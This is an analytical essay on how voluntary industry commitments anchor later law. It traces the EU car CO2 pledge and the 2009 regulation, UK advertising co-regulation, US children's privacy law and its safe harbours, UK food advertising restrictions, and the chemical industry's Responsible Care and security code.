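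Until 2018 a manufacturer that missed its target owed €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A firm that was 5 g over would owe €235 per car, or €117.5 million if it sold 500,000 cars. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same firm would owe €475 per car, about twice as much.

The law also made concessions to manufacturers. Only 65% of a manufacturer's new cars counted in 2012, rising to 75%, 80% and finally 100% in 2015. A car that emitted less than 50 g counted as 3.5 cars in the first two years. Manufacturers could claim up to 7 g for approved technologies whose savings the official test did not measure. Firms with fewer than 10,000 registrations a year could propose their own target. Those with between 10,000 and 300,000 could choose a target 25% below their own 2007 average instead of using the formula. This last option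 favoured firms that had done little during the voluntary years, because they started from a higher figure.

### Pledge, public aim and law compared

| | Public aim (1996) | ACEA's pledge (1998) | Law (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 120 g/km | 140 g/km | 130 g/km from car technology, 120 overall |
| Deadline | 2005, or 2010 at the latest | 2008 | Phased in from 2012 to 2015 |
| Who is bound | No particular firm | ACEA's members together | Each manufacturer, or a group that pools its cars |
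| If missed | No set consequence | The Commission intends to propose a law | A payment for every car sold |

The law was 10 g stricter than the pledge, but it applied in full only seven years after the pledge's deadline. The pledge required a cut of 46 g in the 13 years from 1995. Measured from the 2007 average, the law required a cut of 28 g in eight years. Both come to about 3.5 g a year, so the law in effect enforced the pace of improvement that the industry had promised and failed to deliver.

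The biggest changes were in the last two rows. A manufacturer that fell behind under the pledge risked only a future law that would also apply to its competitors, while the law made it pay for its own excess emissions.

The deadline for the public aim also moved. ACEA had promised to consider in 2003 whether it could move further towards 120 g "by 2012", two years after the ministers' final date. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts this as a postponement that the industry won. The Commission later used 2012 as the deadline in its own strategy. It may have anchored on ACEA's date, but it also had another reason to choose 2012, because the first period for meeting targets under the Kyoto Protocol ended that year.

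### Did the pledge anchor the 130?

The best evidence that the voluntary target shaped the law is the February 2007 assessment, in which the European Commission assumed that manufacturers would reach 140 g on time and stay there until 2020. The Commission made this assumption even though the average car still emitted far more than 140 g and despite acknowledging growing doubts about the voluntary approach. It declined to use a "worst-case" scenario in which manufacturers failed, because it wanted to measure the costs and benefits of moving from 140 to 120 g. It then modelled car limits of 135, 130, 125 and 120 g.

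This baseline left out both the cost and the benefit of cutting emissions from 163 g to 140 g. That made the law's total cost look lower, but it probably made the cost per tonne of CO2 look higher, because the first grams are usually the cheapest to cut.

The European Commission said it would compare its eventual legislative proposal with actual emissions. But its December *Impact Assessment* (2007) treated the level of ambition as settled and examined how to design a law around 130 g. The number therefore came from an earlier analysis that assumed the pledge had been met.

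The law also follows the pledge in more than the number. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that they had followed the voluntary commitments in deciding which cars to include and which emissions to count. Air conditioning, for example, added about 7 g per km to an average car's emissions on the road, but the official test excluded it under both the pledge and the law.

One rival explanation for the 130 is cost. The February assessment estimated how much each further step would cost society per tonne of CO2 avoided:

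| Step in the average for new cars | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| 140 to 135 g | €3 to €50 |
| 135 to 130 g | €58 to €120 |
| 130 to 125 g | €91 to €157 |
| 125 to 120 g | €118 to €198 |

Some of the other measures were much cheaper, and tyre-pressure monitors and gear-shift indicators would even have saved money. Reaching 120 g through car technology alone would have cost €132 per tonne and avoided 403 million tonnes between 2010 and 2020. A package of 130 g plus other measures would have cost €54 per tonne and avoided 429 million. This is a good reason to set a looser target than 120 g for the car itself.

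Cost is a weaker reason for choosing exactly 130 g. Costs rise steadily, with no jump at 130 g, and the ranges for neighbouring steps overlap. The package also included biofuels, at a central estimate of €158 per tonne, which is more than the expected cost of going from 130 to 125 g. In its assessment, the Commission compared two versions of the mixed package in detail. Both used 130 g, so it did not test whether 125 or 135 g would have worked better.

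The other rival explanation is lobbying by states with large car industries. Germany accounted for about half of the value added by the EU car industry in 2003. Deters, who interviewed officials and lobbyists, concludes that Germany largely shaped the law. In the Council, where the member states vote, it could form a blocking minority with other countries, mostly in eastern Europe, where German carmakers had subsidiaries. Greener governments criticised the law as too weak but did not want to lose it altogether.

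But Deters also found that the car-producing states argued less about how strict the limit should be than about whether it should be the same for every manufacturer. France, whose firms made smaller cars, wanted a uniform limit, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, vowed to prevent one. In June 2008 Merkel and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, agreed to keep the 120 g goal but allow a longer phase-in, as DW's *Wheeling and Dealing* (2008) reported. Italy objected that the deal favoured large engines, according to *Cars CO2 deal 'unacceptable'*, an article by the transport campaign group T&E.

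Lobbying therefore explains the weight formula and the slow phase-in better than it explains the 130 g target, which the Commission had announced in February 2007 and which did not change during the negotiations. Germany was not solely responsible for the phase-in, since in October 2007 Parliament had proposed 2015 as the date for a stricter average of 125 g. If the car-producing states influenced the 130 g target, they probably did so inside the Commission before it was announced. Deters reports strong infighting between commissioners along national lines, and Merkel made her threat about a uniform limit only eight days before the announcement.

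Accounts also differ on when the 130 g figure first appeared. Deters writes that the Commission's 1995 strategy already expected 130 g from car technology and 10 g from taxes and labels. If so, the number is older than the pledge and cannot have come from it. According to the Commission's February 2007 assessment, however, only the voluntary commitments had a numerical target under the old strategy, and that target was 140 g.

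Töpfer's 120 g dated from the old test and would have been about 131 g on the new one. Milor notes that negotiators used 120 with either test. The Commission justified the 130 g by cost, not by this conversion, so its closeness to 131 may be a coincidence.

The pledge of 140 g and the public goal of 120 g seem to have set the range, and cost estimates and politics then determined where the law fell within it. The 120 g goal had at least as much influence as the pledge, and Deters describes it as a focal point that survived every round of negotiation. The pledge had no visible influence on the law's longer-term target of 95 g for 2020, which Parliament had demanded in 2007. This evidence does not show whether the law would have been stricter than 130 g without the pledge.

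### Data and lost time

The voluntary period also left the EU with a working system for measuring progress. In 2000 Parliament and the Council set up a scheme under which member states reported the CO2 emissions of newly registered cars, so the Commission did not have to rely on the industry's figures. The 2009 law built on this scheme and added a public list of each manufacturer's target and results, which the pledge had ruled out. The pledge only partly explains the monitoring, because the ministers had asked for it in 1996, two years before ACEA made the pledge, and a binding law would have needed it too.

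The pledge delayed binding limits, but how much depends on whether a directive could have passed in 1998. If the threat of legislation was as serious then as the manufacturers believed, the pledge may have put off binding limits by about a decade. If Deters is right that governments were too divided to adopt any, the delay was shorter, and the 28 g cut between 1995 and 2007 was better than nothing. Not all of that cut was due to the pledge. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission attributed most of the reductions up to 2004 to a shift towards diesel cars. The Commission was also slow to act when progress fell short. Deters reports that it sent the industry warning letters in 2000 and threatened legislation at the end of 2002, but did not propose a law until December 2007. If manufacturers had kept up the pace they promised, average emissions would have reached 130 g in about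 2011, four years before the law applied to all their new cars.

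## How private codes gain legal force: advertising and children's privacy

The European car law took its method of measurement, and perhaps part of its numerical target, from a voluntary agreement. A law can go further and let an industry's own body apply public rules, as Britain does with broadcast advertising, or offer firms a safe harbour, as the United States does with children's privacy online. A government can also ask firms to follow a law before it binds them, as Britain did in 2025 with limits on advertising less healthy food.

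### An industry body that applies public rules

The British advertising industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962 to supervise its voluntary code for advertising outside television and radio. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which represents advertisers, agencies and media owners, writes the code, and the ASA decides whether an advertisement breaks it. The ASA cannot fine anyone, so it relies on bad publicity and on media owners' willingness to refuse advertisements.

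In 1988 the government added a legal backstop, the Control of Misleading Advertisements Regulations. They let a public official, the Director General of Fair Trading, ask a court to stop a misleading advertisement. The Director General could first require complainants to try an established channel such as the ASA. The court had to decide whether the advertisement was misleading, not whether it broke the code, so the code did not become law and its rules on matters such as taste and decency remained voluntary.

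Public regulators, by contrast, had always written and enforced the rules for broadcast advertising. By the end of 2003 Ofcom, the communications regulator, was responsible for them. In October of that year Ofcom provisionally accepted a proposal from the advertising and broadcasting industries to contract the work out to them. It consulted the public until February 2004, and Parliament considered the necessary order that July. Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that this was the first order to contract out any of Ofcom's functions.

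Under Ofcom's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the industry bodies, the Broadcast Committee of Advertising Practice (BCAP) sets and revises the broadcast code. A broadcasting arm of the ASA decides complaints, and a separate company raises the money.

Ofcom can overrule all of the bodies that regulate broadcast advertising, including BCAP and the ASA. BCAP needs Ofcom's approval to change the advertising code, which must serve objectives that Parliament listed in the Communications Act 2003. Broadcasters' licences also require them to meet advertising standards and obey Ofcom's directions, so a channel that ignores the ASA could ultimately lose its licence. The UK government's order, *The Contracting Out (Functions relating to Broadcast Advertising)* (2004), gave the industry no control over some matters, including the ban on political advertising.

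The arrangement ends unless Ofcom renews it. The first term lasted ten years, and a later ASA memorandum records a renewal in March 2015 that ran until November 2024. In 2010 Ofcom also brought in the ASA to regulate advertisements on video-on-demand services, according to the UK government's *Self- and Co-Regulation*.

The industry therefore supplied the institutions, and Parliament set the objectives, the outright bans and the penalties. Public regulators had written the original broadcast codes, which BCAP took over. The industry gained the right to draft changes to these codes and to interpret them from day to day.

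### From a guideline to a statute

The American law on children's privacy borrowed more of its wording from industry. In April 1997 the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), a self-regulatory body that the advertising industry founded in 1974 and pays for, issued guidelines on collecting information from children online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ad Industry to Issue Internet Rules for Kids*, the industry wanted to head off government regulation.

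Critics wanted to ban websites from collecting children's data without a parent's permission, but CARU asked advertisers only to make "reasonable efforts" to get that permission. Its director, Elizabeth Lascoutx, told the newspaper that the need for consensus had prevented stronger rules, because "a self-regulatory program works only if the industry agrees to follow it". She expected the standard to become stricter over time.

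The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, checked whether websites were following such guidelines. In March 1998 its staff examined 1,402 commercial sites, including 212 aimed at children. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998), in *Privacy Online*, reported the results to Congress:

| What the site did or disclosed | Share of the 212 children's sites |
|---|---|
| Collected personal information from children | 89% |
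| Disclosed anything about how it handled information | 54% |
| Told children to ask a parent first | 23% |
| Offered parents a way to have data deleted or left unused | 8% |
| Promised to notify parents | 7% |
| Required a parent's consent beforehand | 1% (three sites) |

The staff counted disclosures generously, accepting even "We reserve the right to do whatever we want with the information we collect". The sites also had warning, because the FTC had announced which directory it would draw them from. But the staff recorded only what sites disclosed, so they may have missed some that involved parents without mentioning it.

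CARU had a much better record in other media. Since 1974, 98% of the firms it investigated had complied with its decisions, though that figure leaves out firms it did not investigate. CARU had no members it could require to follow its guidelines, but it could publish its findings and refer an uncooperative firm to the FTC.

In June 1998 the FTC recommended a law. A bill followed in July, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October. Its main terms can be set beside the CARU guidelines and the FTC's proposal:

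| | CARU guidelines (April 1997) | FTC proposal (June 1998) | Act (October 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Under 12 | 12 and under, with weaker protection for older children | Under 13 |
| Firms covered | Advertisers that choose to follow them | All commercial websites directed to children | Commercial sites directed to children, or that knowingly collect their data |
| When a parent must consent first | If the data allow offline contact, appear publicly or go to third parties | The same three situations | Before any collection, use or disclosure, with listed exceptions |
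| Standard of consent | "Reasonable efforts" | The site must obtain consent | "Verifiable" consent |
| When notice and a right to object are enough | Other identifying data, such as an email address for internal use | An email address needed to take part, for example in a contest | Repeated replies to a child's specific request |

The FTC's proposal is good evidence of anchoring. In a July 1997 letter, FTC staff had already written that sites should get parents' consent before publishing children's data or passing it to third parties. The letter did not list the third situation, in which the data would let someone contact a child offline. That situation was in CARU's guidelines, and the FTC probably took it from there.

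Congress then reversed the default by requiring consent unless an exception applies, whereas the guidelines had required it only in listed situations. If a site wanted a ten-year-old's email address to send its own advertisements, CARU would have allowed it to proceed after notifying the parents and giving them a chance to object, but the Act requires the parents to agree first. If the child has asked for a regular newsletter, notice and a chance to object are enough under both the guidelines and the Act.

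The standard of consent has a mixed origin. The FTC staff's letter called for "actual or verifiable" consent, and Landesberg and colleagues suggested a signed form, a credit card number or a digital signature. They doubted that an ordinary email would be enough, since most children shared their parents' address. But Congress defined verifiable consent as "any reasonable effort", given the available technology, to ensure that a parent is notified and agrees. This is close to CARU's phrase, although "reasonable effort" is so common in law that Congress may not have borrowed it from CARU. The bigger difference from CARU's code is that a site that makes no such effort now breaks the law.

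Congress also added terms beyond consent. A site may not require a child to give more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or compete for a prize. Parents can see what a site has collected and stop it from using the data further. The FTC can seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general can sue. The Act also bars states from imposing inconsistent liability, a limited form of federal preemption.

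The idea of parental consent may also have come from the Center for Media Education and the Consumer Federation of America, which campaigned together as CME/CFA. They submitted guidelines to the FTC in June 1996, ten months before CARU issued its own, and wanted full disclosure and mandatory parental consent. The Act's default rule is closer to their position than to CARU's.

Congress legislated only for children's privacy, even though 54% of children's sites disclosed something about their handling of personal information, compared with only 14% of general websites. In 1999 a majority of the FTC's commissioners recommended giving self-regulation of general online privacy more time, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online*. The law therefore came first in the part of the industry that was performing better and had the more detailed code. CARU's work may have made a law easier to write. It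 is also much easier to win votes for protecting children than for regulating every commercial website, which alone may explain why Congress acted only on children's privacy.

### Complying with the law by following a code

The Act also gave codes like CARU's a continuing role. Under its safe harbour clause, a website can meet the FTC's requirements by following self-regulatory guidelines that the FTC has approved (U.S. Code, *Safe harbors*). The Act's main duties were to begin 18 months after enactment, in April 2000, but Congress allowed a delay of up to another year if the FTC was slow to rule on the first application for approval (U.S. Code, 2022).

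An approved code must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule. The organisation running it must independently assess each participating firm at least once a year, discipline those that break the code and report to the FTC. A code can also include requirements that the law does not. Firms that join CARU's safe harbour programme, for example, must follow its general guidelines on advertising to children as well as the privacy rules.

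On paper, a safe harbour cannot lower the standard. The weak point is enforcement, since the firms that a programme assesses also pay its fees. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) records one comment that this arrangement creates a "natural conflict" because programmes have an incentive to attract more members. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which runs an approved programme for the games industry, replied that FTC oversight is robust.

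The 2025 amendments responded mainly by requiring more information. Programmes must now:

- publish a list of the websites and services they have certified;
- tell the FTC which firms have joined or left, how the programme makes its money and how it decides whom to discipline;
- pass on the complaints they receive about breaches of their guidelines;
- review firms' data security as well as their privacy practices;
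- report every three years on the technology they use to assess firms.

Another programme, kidSAFE, objected that security reviews were beyond the programmes' competence and would force them to raise their fees. ESRB feared that programmes would have to become security auditors. The FTC answered that its rule had always covered security and that small firms should be cheaper to review. CARU said it had been doing such reviews for more than 20 years.

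The FTC did not require programmes to publish their assessments of individual firms, reasoning that publicity might discourage programmes from identifying problems. ESRB had made a similar argument about reports to the FTC, and the agency agreed that a programme need not report a problem that a firm fixes promptly without being disciplined. The FTC also decided against separate rules on conflicts of interest. Without published assessments, parents can check whether a programme has certified a site, but not how well the site did.

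### A voluntary start before a delayed law

The industry contributed an early start date to Britain's restrictions on advertising less healthy food. In 2022 Parliament banned advertisements for these products on television and on-demand services between 5:30 am and 9 pm, and in paid online media at any time. Whether a product counts as less healthy depends partly on a nutrient score. According to Lewis Silkin's *ASA issues final guidance on less healthy food advertising restrictions* (2025), small and medium-sized firms are exempt, and the ban does not cover radio, the press or posters.

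The government postponed the ban from January 2023 to October 2025 and then to January 2026 (Taylor Wessing, *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising*, 2025). The last delay came from a dispute over brand advertising. The law applies only if people could reasonably be expected to identify an advertisement as being for a particular less healthy product. Ministers had maintained since the law was going through Parliament that it would not affect advertisements for a brand alone. But the law did not explicitly exempt them, and an advertisement for a well-known chocolate brand may make people think of a particular bar even if it doesn't show the bar.

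CAP and BCAP, the committees that write the advertising industry's codes, had to write the guidance on how to apply the ban. CMS's *Delays to crunch time* reports that they disputed whether the rules as drafted allowed the exemption that ministers described. They therefore read the law more strictly than the government did.

Advertisers wanted to know which campaigns would be legal before they paid for them. On 22 May 2025 the government announced that it would write an exemption into law, so that businesses could "invest with confidence". It moved the start of the ban from 1 October 2025 to 5 January 2026 to make time for a consultation. Advertisers and broadcasters agreed to follow the restrictions from 1 October anyway.

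The UK government's *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions for less healthy food* (2025) records consultation replies from 47 organisations. Of these, 34 were food businesses, advertisers, broadcasters, news outlets or their trade associations, 10 were charities or other non-governmental organisations, and 3 were local authorities. The government asked only whether its draft was clear, and treated objections to the exemption itself as out of scope.

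Under the final regulations, the ASA first considers whether an advertisement may be for an identifiable less healthy product. If so, the advertisement can still be lawful as a brand advertisement, provided it does not depict a specific less healthy product by its image, name, logo or other branding. A company can advertise a range of chocolate under the range's name and logo, but it cannot show an unwrapped bar that looks just like one on sale. Selling the same chocolate as both bars and buttons does not create a range.

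The draft protected only companies whose brand shares a name with one of their less healthy products. In response to the consultation, the government extended this protection to product range names that were in use before 16 July 2025. It also tightened the draft by listing brand characters among the ways an advertisement can depict a product, and by extending the rule on photographs to any equally realistic image.

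None of these terms came from the voluntary agreement. Ministers had taken their position on brands years earlier, so the agreement did not cause the brand exemption, although it made the delay easier to defend. It was also a weak substitute for the law. The ASA would not investigate complaints about advertisements that appeared before 5 January, according to Browne Jacobson's *Less healthy food advertising restrictions update*, and a House of Lords committee called the promised compliance unenforceable.

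It was also somewhat unclear what firms had promised. The government said the agreement followed its policy intentions, but Mondaq's *Less healthy food ads are off the menu from 1st October* reports that the pledge named draft guidance from December 2023 as its standard. *Regulatory Obstacles to Innovation* (Singleton, 1999) had warned that self-regulation under government pressure lacks the safeguards of formal rulemaking. The exemption at least went through a public consultation, while the pledge rested on an agreement between the government and the industry.

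The Advertising Association's *Less Healthy Food Advertising Restrictions* confirms that the voluntary pledge ended and the ban took legal effect on 5 January 2026. The ban's effect on children's diets is harder to establish. The government expects it to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from them, which is only one or two calories per child per day. That estimate dates from 2021, before the government had defined the exemption in law, so it does not show how much the exemption weakens the ban. The government has promised to examine the exemption when it reviews the wider regulations.

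### Whose terms the law preserves

Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that public regulation often builds on systems that private bodies developed first. American securities regulation, for instance, grew out of the rules of stock exchanges. They explain that this pattern gives an industry that considers regulation inevitable a reason to regulate itself early and so shape the rules.

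A private code can become a target for lobbying once laws refer to it. Valentine, a former general counsel of the FTC, describes a dispute over the National Electrical Code, which was written by a private association and adopted into law by many American states. The code approved only steel conduit for electrical wiring. When a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, steel interests recruited 230 new members to vote against it and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct, rejecting the defence that it was a protected attempt to influence government.

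None of the advertising and privacy laws gives a private vote such direct legal effect. BCAP needs Ofcom's approval to change the broadcast code, and the FTC must approve the codes in its safe harbour. When the FTC tightened its rule in 2025, it gave the safe harbour programmes six months to submit revised guidelines. In both cases, a public regulator can raise the standard without the industry's agreement.

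Supporters of such laws can also point to the firms that never signed the code. When CARU's guidelines were voluntary, only three of the 212 children's sites required parental consent. The Act applied to all commercial sites directed to children under 13, so a site could no longer avoid the duty by ignoring CARU, although this did not guarantee that every site would comply. The Act also changed the position of the Direct Marketing Association, whose own guidelines had not called for prior parental consent even when a site passed children's data to others. The association later helped FTC staff write a guide to complying with the Act.

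Terms are harder to change when they are in the statute or when they protect established firms. The British exemption for shared names, for example, protects established firms because a company that launches a range after July 2025 cannot use it. Some respondents called this unfair to newcomers. The government answered that new companies can avoid the problem by choosing a different name.

The age limit in the American Act has lasted even longer. The original bill would have given some protection to everyone under 16, according to ProPublica's *S.2326*, but Congress settled on under 13. That was close to CARU's limit of under 12, although Congress had its own precedent in a 1992 law that restricted the advertising of premium-rate telephone services to children under 12. The FTC amended its rule in 2013 and 2025, but only Congress can raise the age in the statute. In March 2026, more than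 27 years after Congress left teenagers out, the Senate took up a bill to extend the law to them, according to the Congressional Record's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act*.

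## How voluntary programmes build data and routines that a law can use: chemicals

A voluntary programme can provide a later law with data that regulators lack and procedures that firms already follow. In the chemical industry, trade associations added a security code for chemical plants to Responsible Care, their general code, and firms volunteered safety data on their products. The security code's path into law is the easiest to trace.

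### What Responsible Care required

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, Canadian producers had already been working on guiding principles for what became Responsible Care, and their association made the programme mandatory for its members after the disaster. The trade magazine Chemical Processing dates the American version to 1988. Members of the main American association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), ratified it in October 1989. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version by 2000.

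The firms shared a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Dow's Canadian company found that people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while people farther away judged it by their image of the industry. A firm with clean plants was therefore still harmed by its competitors' accidents, and it risked being subject to any legislation those accidents provoked. Von Knebel lists the wish to get ahead of regulators among the industry's motives. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

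According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), American members had to follow ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. They required firms to have certain procedures and staff, but set no emissions levels. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper.

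Each firm rated its own progress once a year on a six-point scale, from taking no action to reassessing practices already in place, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the American association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association, like its Canadian counterpart, had never expelled a firm for ignoring the programme.

### Did members pollute less?

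King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the American chemical industry from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, the same federal data on which Maxwell and colleagues tested their model of forestalling. Members' self-assessments would have been of little use for this comparison because firms outside the programme did not make any.

The sample included 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its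 releases were above or below that estimate.

Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that polluted more than their size and business would predict. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their part of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that second analysis relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that the study found no sign of a benefit and only weaker evidence of harm.

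Weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its effect.

Selection bias can also distort the comparison between the two groups. The programme may look worse than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to learn from others, or better if firms that were going to cut pollution anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

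Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method depends on firms joining Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant has its own pollution. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining requires less extra work from Dow, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana may then end up in the programme for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used such characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict membership, along with factors such as whether the firm belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

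They found that members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the gap equals three to four years of the industry's normal progress. It does not mean that members' pollution was rising.

The approach is weaker if a company's other plants affect pollution directly, as they would if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana as well. That error would make the programme look better, so it cannot explain the result. Earlier membership of the association is a more doubtful predictor, because the firms that had joined by then may have differed in ways that also affected their later pollution. The size of the estimate also changed between versions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no reduction in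 pollution per employee on average, and a 7 to 9% increase in air pollution in only a few of the analyses. Both versions agree with King and Lenox that members did not cut pollution faster.

The programme also covered safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, found that membership reduced accidents. A firm bears much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant, so even if nobody checks, it has more reason to follow a safety code than a pollution code.

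### Free riding and the industry's reply

King and Lenox attribute their results to free riding inside the programme. Membership reassured the public and could help protect a firm in a lawsuit, since the firm could point out that it had followed accepted practice. A member received these benefits even if it changed nothing, because outsiders could not easily tell members apart. The programme may have made it harder to distinguish them by giving them all the same label.

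Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, were also overseen by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Chemical producers had no comparable legal means of enforcing their code, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

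The industry replied that the programme had changed. Terry Yosie, a representative of the association, told the Duke Chronicle for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that by 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From May 2004 the association published each member's results on a set of performance measures, according to the National Academies. By 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. A firm with more than 40 sites had to have at least eight of them inspected.

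This change answered the main criticism of the programme's design, and King has argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his and Lenox's research helped bring it about. But firms still chose and paid their own auditors, who could confirm that a firm had a management system without checking whether it polluted less. Von Knebel cites a 2019 study that found that the certification had no discernible effect on plants' emissions.

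According to an industry account that von Knebel quotes, laws and regulations required about 13% of what was in Responsible Care's codes when the programme began and about 75% by 2000. This increase does not show that legislators copied the codes, because Bhopal and the accidents that followed it prompted both the programme and new public rules on plant safety. The two would probably have converged anyway. The increase explains why the association wanted new commitments, since a programme that mostly repeats the law no longer earns its members a reputation for doing more than they have to.

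### The security code and the law of 2006

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians worried that terrorists might turn a chemical plant into a weapon. The ACC adopted a security code in June 2002, and the association's security director described it to a Senate committee three years later. As Durbin (2005), in *Testimony of Martin J. Durbin*, explained, each member had to:

- sort its sites into four tiers by risk;
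- assess how vulnerable each site was, using methods from Sandia National Laboratories and the chemical engineers' professional institute;
- introduce security measures in proportion to the risk, taking safer processes into account;
- have outsiders whom the local community trusted, such as police or fire officers, confirm that the physical measures were in place.

Members had completed assessments at all 2,040 of their facilities by then and had spent more than $2 billion on safety and security.

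Public authorities used the code before Congress did. Maryland passed a law that mirrored it, and Baltimore accepted the code as another way to comply with a city ordinance. The Coast Guard, which regulates security at ports, approved it as an alternative programme under a 2002 federal law.

Durbin nevertheless asked the Senate for a national law. The association's members owned only about 7% of the facilities that handled large amounts of hazardous material, according to a 2003 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. An official at the Department of Homeland Security estimated that about a fifth of high-risk plants had not taken steps like the members'. Members would gain from a law that made these competitors spend money too, much as the firm in Denicolò's model gains when its rival has to adopt the clean technology. Durbin also wanted to avoid a "patchwork"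 of state laws, and asked that the department be allowed to credit members for what they had already spent.

In October 2006 Congress put a short provision into the department's annual spending law. It combined parts of a House and a Senate bill and gave the department authority for three years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* explains. The provision and the regulations that followed, known as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), can be set beside the industry's code:

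| | Industry code (2002) | Federal law and rules (2006–2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | ACC members and partner firms | Any plant the department considers high-risk, except water plants and port facilities |
| Sorting by risk | Four tiers | Tiers |
| Vulnerability assessment | Required | Required |
| Choice of measures | The firm's, in proportion to risk | The firm's, if its plan meets 18 performance standards |
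| Safer processes | The firm must take them into account | No requirement |
| Who checks | Outsiders such as police or fire officers | Federal inspectors |
| If a firm fails | It can lose its membership | The department can order it to correct the problem |

A performance standard sets a result that a plant must achieve and lets the plant choose how. A plant had to secure its perimeter, for example, but could choose its mix of fences, lighting, cameras and guards. The *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations* (2006) barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. Durbin had asked for this flexibility, arguing that firms faced different risks. He also cited the department's view that uniform measures would be predictable and could therefore help an attacker.

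The statute also let the department approve "alternative security programs" from private bodies if they met the law's requirements. This resembles a safe harbour, except that approval was at the department's discretion. A 2014 House bill would have required it to accept such programmes for site security plans, according to *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility*.

The resemblance between code and law is strong enough to suggest anchoring. Von Knebel points out that the law's rules used the code's term "security vulnerability assessment" and followed nearly the same sequence of steps, and Chemical Processing reports that the department looked at the code when it wrote its standards. The American Chemistry Council wrote in *The Race for Chemical Security* (2008) that its code had laid the foundation, though it had an obvious interest in claiming credit. Some of the shared features may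 have come from elsewhere. Sandia and the engineers' institute had developed the assessment methods, the 2002 port security law already required assessments and plans, and the department took most of its list of dangerous chemicals from an environmental programme.

Existing routines also helped the Department of Homeland Security act quickly. Congress gave it six months to write the rules, and its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) appeared in April, almost exactly on time. By then, many of the largest plants had done an assessment for the association or the Coast Guard, so firms as well as officials were familiar with the idea.

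### The safer processes that Congress left out

Guards and fences make a plant harder to attack, while a safer process reduces the harm an attack could do. If a plant replaces a poisonous gas with a harmless substance, terrorists cannot release the gas. Engineers call this approach "inherent safety".

A bill that Senator Jon Corzine introduced in October 2001 would have required high-risk plants to adopt safer technology where practicable. A Senate committee unanimously approved a version of it in July 2002, but the Senate never passed it. The bill came before the industry's code, so it gives some idea of what a law might have required without the code, although Corzine introduced it within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

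Durbin opposed letting officials approve or reject a firm's choice of process. He argued that a safer process often exchanges one risk for another. A plant that stores less of a dangerous chemical needs more truck deliveries through the neighbourhood. Chlorofluorocarbons once seemed a safe choice because they do not burn, but scientists later discovered that they damage the ozone layer. He also said that engineers had no accepted way to measure inherent safety, so a regulator would have no standard to judge a plant against.

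These are reasonable objections to a rule that prescribes one process for every plant. They are weaker against a duty to examine the alternatives and explain the choice, because the industry's code already required members to consider safer processes. GAO had visited ten members' plants and found that seven had changed their processes as part of their security work.

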